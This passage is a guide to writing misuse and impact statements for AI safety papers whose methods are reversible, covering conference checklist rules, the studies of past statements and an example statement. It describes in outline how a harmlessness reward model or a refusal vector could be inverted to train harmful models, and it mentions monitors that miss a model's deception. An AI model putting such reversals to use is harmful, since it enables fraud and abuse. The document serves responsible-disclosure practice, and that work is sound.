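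A year later, NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist that dozens of researchers had helped develop. It drew on earlier reproducibility checklists and on guidance for reporting negative impacts. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, based its own checklist largely on this one, so an author who moves a paper between the two venues will answer many of the same questions.

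### What the venues require in 2026

The table compares NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for most ACL conferences, with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

| Venue | What authors submit | How they can avoid discussing harms |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist, published with the paper | Answer "No" or "N/A" and give a short reason |
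| ICML | A separate impact statement | Use a stock statement that nothing needs highlighting |
| ICLR | An optional ethics statement | Leave it out |
| ACL Rolling Review | A checklist in the submission form | Answer "No" and give a reason |

NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. Authors may discuss harms anywhere in the paper, under any heading, but discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit. ICML requires a separate section before the references and doesn't count it towards the page limit.

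ICLR's optional ethics statement doesn't count toward the page limit either. Its suggested topics include potentially harmful insights and methodologies, which fits a reversible safety method. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* requires authors to say whether they discussed the potential risks of their work, including deliberate misuse. Answering "No" isn't grounds for rejection, but a submission that systematically omits both answers and reasons will be rejected without review. In 2025, EMNLP, an ACL conference, began publishing the answers for accepted papers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) says one reason is that people may think more carefully when others can see their answers.

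Authors can satisfy all these rules without looking for a reversal, but saying nothing carries some risk. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook lists failing to discuss a method's dual-use implications as an example of a clear ethics concern. ICML warns authors that its stock statement will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. At both conferences, ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper but can't reject it. The program chairs can reject one in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality.

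Researchers who submit a reversible method should also check what the venue will publish. ICML now publishes the original submission of every accepted paper, including supplementary material, alongside the final version. If researchers upload a reward model for the reviewers and remove it after an ethics review, ICML could still publish it with the original submission. They should decide what to withhold before they submit.

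Withholding material can conflict with the rules on reproducibility. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a paper unfavorably if nobody can reproduce it. But it allows authors to limit access to a model if other researchers have some way to check the result. It also doesn't let reviewers reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. Giving replicators controlled access should normally satisfy these rules, but publishing only a claim that the method works would not.

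### Specific misuse and generic algorithms

In its checklist guidelines, NeurIPS asks authors to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application, but it doesn't expect them to list every conceivable misuse. For example, authors who improve image generators might mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. Authors who propose a generic algorithm for training neural networks needn't mention that it could help someone train a deepfake generator faster.

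Most reversible safety methods require discussion in the ethics statement. Unlike a generic training algorithm, which speeds up harmful and harmless projects alike, a reward model for harmlessness contains information about what is harmful. Someone can reverse it by changing the sign of the reward, so the path from the paper to the harm is about as direct as it could be.

A harder case is a paper that presents a general way to find steering vectors and demonstrates it on a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The risk from the procedure is fairly generic, but the refusal vector adds a more specific one, especially if the authors release it. A practical test is to describe the harmful use in one sentence and replace the paper's contribution in that sentence with some other efficient training method. If the sentence is still true, the risk is probably generic. If the sentence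 depends on something in the paper that separates harmful from harmless behaviour, the authors should discuss the risk.

In its 2021 guidelines, NeurIPS told authors to point out a direct path to harm "even if it's not specific to your work". The 2026 version omits those words. The older, broader wording suits reversible methods better, because many papers on refusal training or steering present methods that can be reversed in the same way. If each author leaves out the reversal as common knowledge, a developer new to the field may never read about it. One sentence and a reference to an earlier discussion would be enough.

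The journal TMLR notes in its ethics guidelines that real-world harm can also come from many papers together, which makes it hard to attribute to any one of them. Under the same guidelines, a paper presenting a new way to attack models would be expected to include defences or other ways to reduce the harm, as is standard in computer security. A safety method that becomes an attack when reversed seems to call for the same treatment, although its authors may not think of their work as an attack paper.

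An ethics statement that discusses only reversal would leave out two other kinds of harm mentioned in the NeurIPS guidelines. One occurs when a technology works as intended, as when a government uses refusal training to censor political criticism. The other occurs when a technology gives wrong results, as when a developer trusts a monitor that has missed a model's deception.

A separate checklist item covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. This item applies to a team that releases a collection of harmful requests or a classifier, even if the team's finished chatbot is safer than the original.

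### What authors have written

Nanayakkara and two colleagues put the 1,899 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020 in random order and analysed the impact statements of 300, stopping when further statements added little new. One of the three coded the statements, and all three met regularly to discuss the themes.

Some statements were much more specific than others. One paper described its possible effects on parole decisions in detail, while others named a broad field without explaining how the work would affect it. Some authors said the consequences were hard to discuss because they would depend on the application. Others wrote only about benefits. Some described technical consequences, such as a more robust system, without saying what these would mean for people.

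"The consequences depend on the application" is a particularly poor excuse when a safety method is reversible. That is true of nearly any tool, but in this case the authors already know that reversing the method is at least one harmful application.

The conference's own figures suggest that many authors put little effort into the statement. About 9% of submissions had no impact section, although accepted papers had to add one, and most sections ran to about 100 words. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. It found "nonchalance" about the statement and a sense that it was a burden. Most respondents had spent less than two hours on it, and respondents wanted examples to follow. Another early analysis, by Boyarskaya and colleagues, covered 35 statements from papers posted before the conference.

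This evidence comes from the first year of the rule, when the guidance was thin, so it may not describe authors in 2026. It also can't show whether writing a statement changes what authors do, because a team that withheld a dangerous dataset after long discussion could produce a paragraph similar to that of a team that wrote its statement an hour before the deadline. To measure the effect, researchers would have to record authors' release plans before the statements were written and compare those plans with what the authors released.

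Some more recent evidence comes from the pilot in which Navaie found no independent checks in ten alignment papers. Nine of the papers discussed remaining risks or uncertainties. Of the ten, four were on reinforcement learning from human feedback, three on attacking or evaluating models, two on interpretability and one on robustness.

Ten papers are far too few to establish how common it is to discuss remaining risk or to cite an independent check. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that discuss remaining risk runs from 59.6% to 98.2%. If only 60% of alignment papers discussed it, a random sample of ten would include nine or more that did about 5% of the time. If 20% of papers cited an independent check, a random sample of ten would include none that did about 11% of the time. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way.

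The standard for the nine papers was also low, since they only had to include a substantive discussion of limitations. A paper could pass by stating that its method had been tried on few models, without mentioning that anyone might reverse the method. The pilot therefore suggests that alignment researchers are used to writing about possible flaws in their results, but it doesn't measure how often they discuss malicious use.

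### Why safety papers need statements too

In *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers who work on making AI safer or fairer shouldn't assume that their own papers are mostly harmless. They observe that conferences on responsible AI had not explicitly enforced the kind of reflection that general machine-learning conferences required, even though the idea came partly from the responsible-AI community. They add that many papers in the field don't discuss adverse impacts.

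Their examples mostly concern fairness and ethics. A well-intentioned method can make a harmful technology look legitimate, or lead a company to complete a checklist instead of asking whether it should build the system. The argument also applies to safety methods, and is arguably stronger there, because someone can turn a reversible method directly against its purpose.

Olteanu and colleagues recommend that authors separately discuss how their background and goals shaped the work, the ethical problems they met while doing it, its limitations, and the harm it might do once other people use it. These distinctions are useful for a safety paper that relied on people paid to label harmful answers. The distress of reading those answers is an ethical problem in the research, errors in the labels are a limitation, and a malicious actor's use of the labels is an adverse impact. A statement that covers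 only the distress and the errors might look thorough but omit the risk that someone reverses the method.

They also recommend listing possible harms before considering remedies, because authors otherwise tend to concentrate on the harms they know how to fix. This is good advice for reversible methods, since the most serious reversal may be one that nobody can block.

The paper includes its own adverse impact statement. Olteanu and colleagues acknowledge that harms are hard to foresee, that researchers often lack the time and training to anticipate them, and that too many requirements could discourage researchers from taking the task seriously or from doing responsible-AI research at all. Statements might merely reproduce the views of people who already shape the field. Statements about an author's background could also harm marginalised researchers or reveal who wrote an anonymous submission.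 These are good reasons to keep the requirement short and provide examples, but they don't justify exempting safety research.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, is a precedent from within safety research. It has a section on side effects for each research direction. An author could write one for a single method with much less effort.

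### Testing four common claims

Authors who do discuss misuse often rely on one of four reassuring claims. Any of them may be true, but each needs evidence.

Authors who claim that the benefits outweigh the risks should say who will use the method, how much harm that is likely to prevent, and how much harm malicious actors could add. They should also compare the planned release with a more cautious one, because the claim can be true even if the cautious release would be the better choice. Suppose that releasing everything would prevent 2 units of harm and add 1, while withholding the reward model would prevent 1.8 units and add 0.3. The benefits outweigh the risks either way, but the cautious release gives a net reduction of 1.5 units and the full release only 1.

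Authors who claim that the harm is already possible need to name the existing route to it and show that this route produces the same kind of harm as reversing their method, with the same access and at a similar cost and level of skill. Even when the harm is the same, "possible" is a weak standard. If an existing technique works in 40% of attempts and the reversal works in 90%, the paper makes each attempt more than twice as likely to succeed. The best evidence is a direct comparison of the two techniques on the same model, using a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

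A research-only licence may deter a company with lawyers and give a website grounds for removing a copy, but it won't deter a fraudster who downloads the file anonymously. It could even worsen the balance of benefit and harm by preventing small companies from using the method in their products without stopping malicious actors. NeurIPS recommends licences that set out the intended use, and they are worth having, but a licence is weak evidence that misuse will be rare. Authors who cite one as a safeguard should explain who checks applicants, what the checks cover, and what happens if a recipient breaks the terms. If anyone can click "I agree" and download the file, the authors should assess the risk as though the release were public.

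Authors who claim that **misuse is easy to detect** should report how many attempts their detector missed, how many innocent users it flagged, and whether anyone wrote the test cases to evade it. They must also say who will run the detector, since a malicious actor with a private copy can leave it out, just as they can leave out the check on role descriptions.

Small tests can make a detector look better than it is. If it catches all n malicious test cases, a rough upper limit on the share it would miss, at 95% confidence, is

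3/n

After 25 cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 12%. The authors would need about 300 cases without a miss to claim a rate below 1%. The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real attempts, which is doubtful if the authors invented them all.

### A weak statement and a better one

Consider again the invented team that built a reward model for harmlessness and used it to make an open-weight chatbot safer. Its first draft might read:

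> Our method makes language models safer and will benefit society. Like any technology, it could be misused, but similar harms are already possible and we believe the benefits outweigh the risks. We release our code, data and reward model for research purposes only. Misuse would be easy to detect.

This statement would probably pass at a venue that checks only whether one exists. But it would fit almost any other safety paper unchanged, and it makes all four claims without evidence. A reviewer couldn't tell from it whether the team had noticed that someone could reverse the reward.

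A better version, with invented findings, might read:

> Our reward model gives high scores to harmless answers. Someone could reverse the scores and train a language model to give harmful ones. We tested this on a harmless substitute by reversing a reward for cheerful text, and the model reliably wrote gloomy text. The reversal requires our reward model or a similar one, and either the weights of a language model or a training service that accepts custom rewards. We estimate that a person who has trained models before could do it in two days for about $300. The people most likely to try it want a chatbot for fraud or abuse. They can already download models that don't refuse such requests, and on our harmless task an existing public technique worked about as well as the reversal for less money, so we expect publication to help them little. We are less confident about people who want a model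 that suggests harmful acts without being asked, because we found no comparable public model. We publish the method, the training code, all our safety results and the weights of the safer chatbot. We withhold the reward model, most of the training data and the settings that worked best in the reversal test. Someone could rebuild the reward model by collecting new human judgements, which cost us about $50,000, so these restrictions make the reversal harder but don't prevent it. Three of the eight small developers we consulted said they would use the method. We warned two providers of training services 90 days before publication, and one has restricted custom rewards. Researchers who want to check our results can apply to a university archive for the withheld files. A committee that includes two people from outside the team will review the restrictions in October 2027, or sooner if someone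 publishes a similar reward model.

The second statement is useful partly because a critic can disagree with it. A reviewer might know of a cheaper way to rebuild the reward model, or think that the comparison on cheerful text is weak evidence about fraud. The statement also acknowledges where its estimate is weakest, so reviewers and later researchers know what to examine.

This statement is longer than most published ones, but not by as much as it may seem. The facts come from decisions the team has already made, so writing it should take an afternoon. At NeurIPS, the team could put the full version in an appendix and keep the first three paragraphs in the main text. The checklist would need only a sentence such as "Yes, Section 6 describes how someone could reverse our reward model and what we withhold."

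The team may need to change some details for anonymous review. Naming the archive could identify the team's university, so the submitted version should say only that an archive holds the files. The statement should describe the reversal in no more detail than a reader needs to judge the decision. A reader who knows what a reward is can guess that someone might reverse it, so mentioning that possibility adds little risk. If a reversal is dangerous and hard to guess, the team should ask the program chairs before submitting how to describe it confidentially.

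### Questions for reviewers

Reviewers often have only a few hours for a paper and may know less about its risks than the authors do. The following questions should help them find the gaps in a statement quickly:

1. Does it name a specific reversal, or does it refer only to "misuse"?
2. Does it cover every file the authors plan to release, including data, classifiers and reward models?
3. Who could carry out the reversal, and what access, skill and money would they need?
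4. Have the authors compared the reversal with the best existing route to the same harm?
5. If the main safeguard failed completely, would the authors still want to publish?
6. Could a reader rebuild the withheld parts from the paper, the code and the supplementary material?
7. Do the withheld parts include evidence for the main claim? If so, has anyone outside the team checked it?
8. Who will reconsider the restrictions, and when?

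The fifth question is often the most informative. If the answer is no, the reviewer should ask for outside tests of the safeguard.

How a reviewer should respond to an unsatisfactory answer depends on the risk involved. If the authors have overlooked an obvious reversal that adds little risk, a reviewer can ask for a few sentences in the final version. If they plan to release a file that could do serious harm, the reviewer should ask them to withhold it or justify releasing it. NeurIPS lets reviewers decide whether a missing discussion of dual use calls for revision or rejection. Reviewers who need an expert's opinion can flag the paper for ethics review, but according to the handbook, they should not lower its score for the same concern beforehand.

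The handbook also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. Otherwise, a team that tested its method and reported that it could be reversed could do worse in review than a team that never ran the test. A reviewer who thinks the risk is too high should object to the release plan, not to the disclosure.

Reviewers can also create an information hazard, because NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers. A reviewer who explains a reversal the authors missed may therefore make it public. A general remark in the review, such as "the authors should consider misuse of the classifier", is usually safe. The reviewer can put the details in a separate comment that only the area chair, who oversees the paper's review, and the senior organisers can read.
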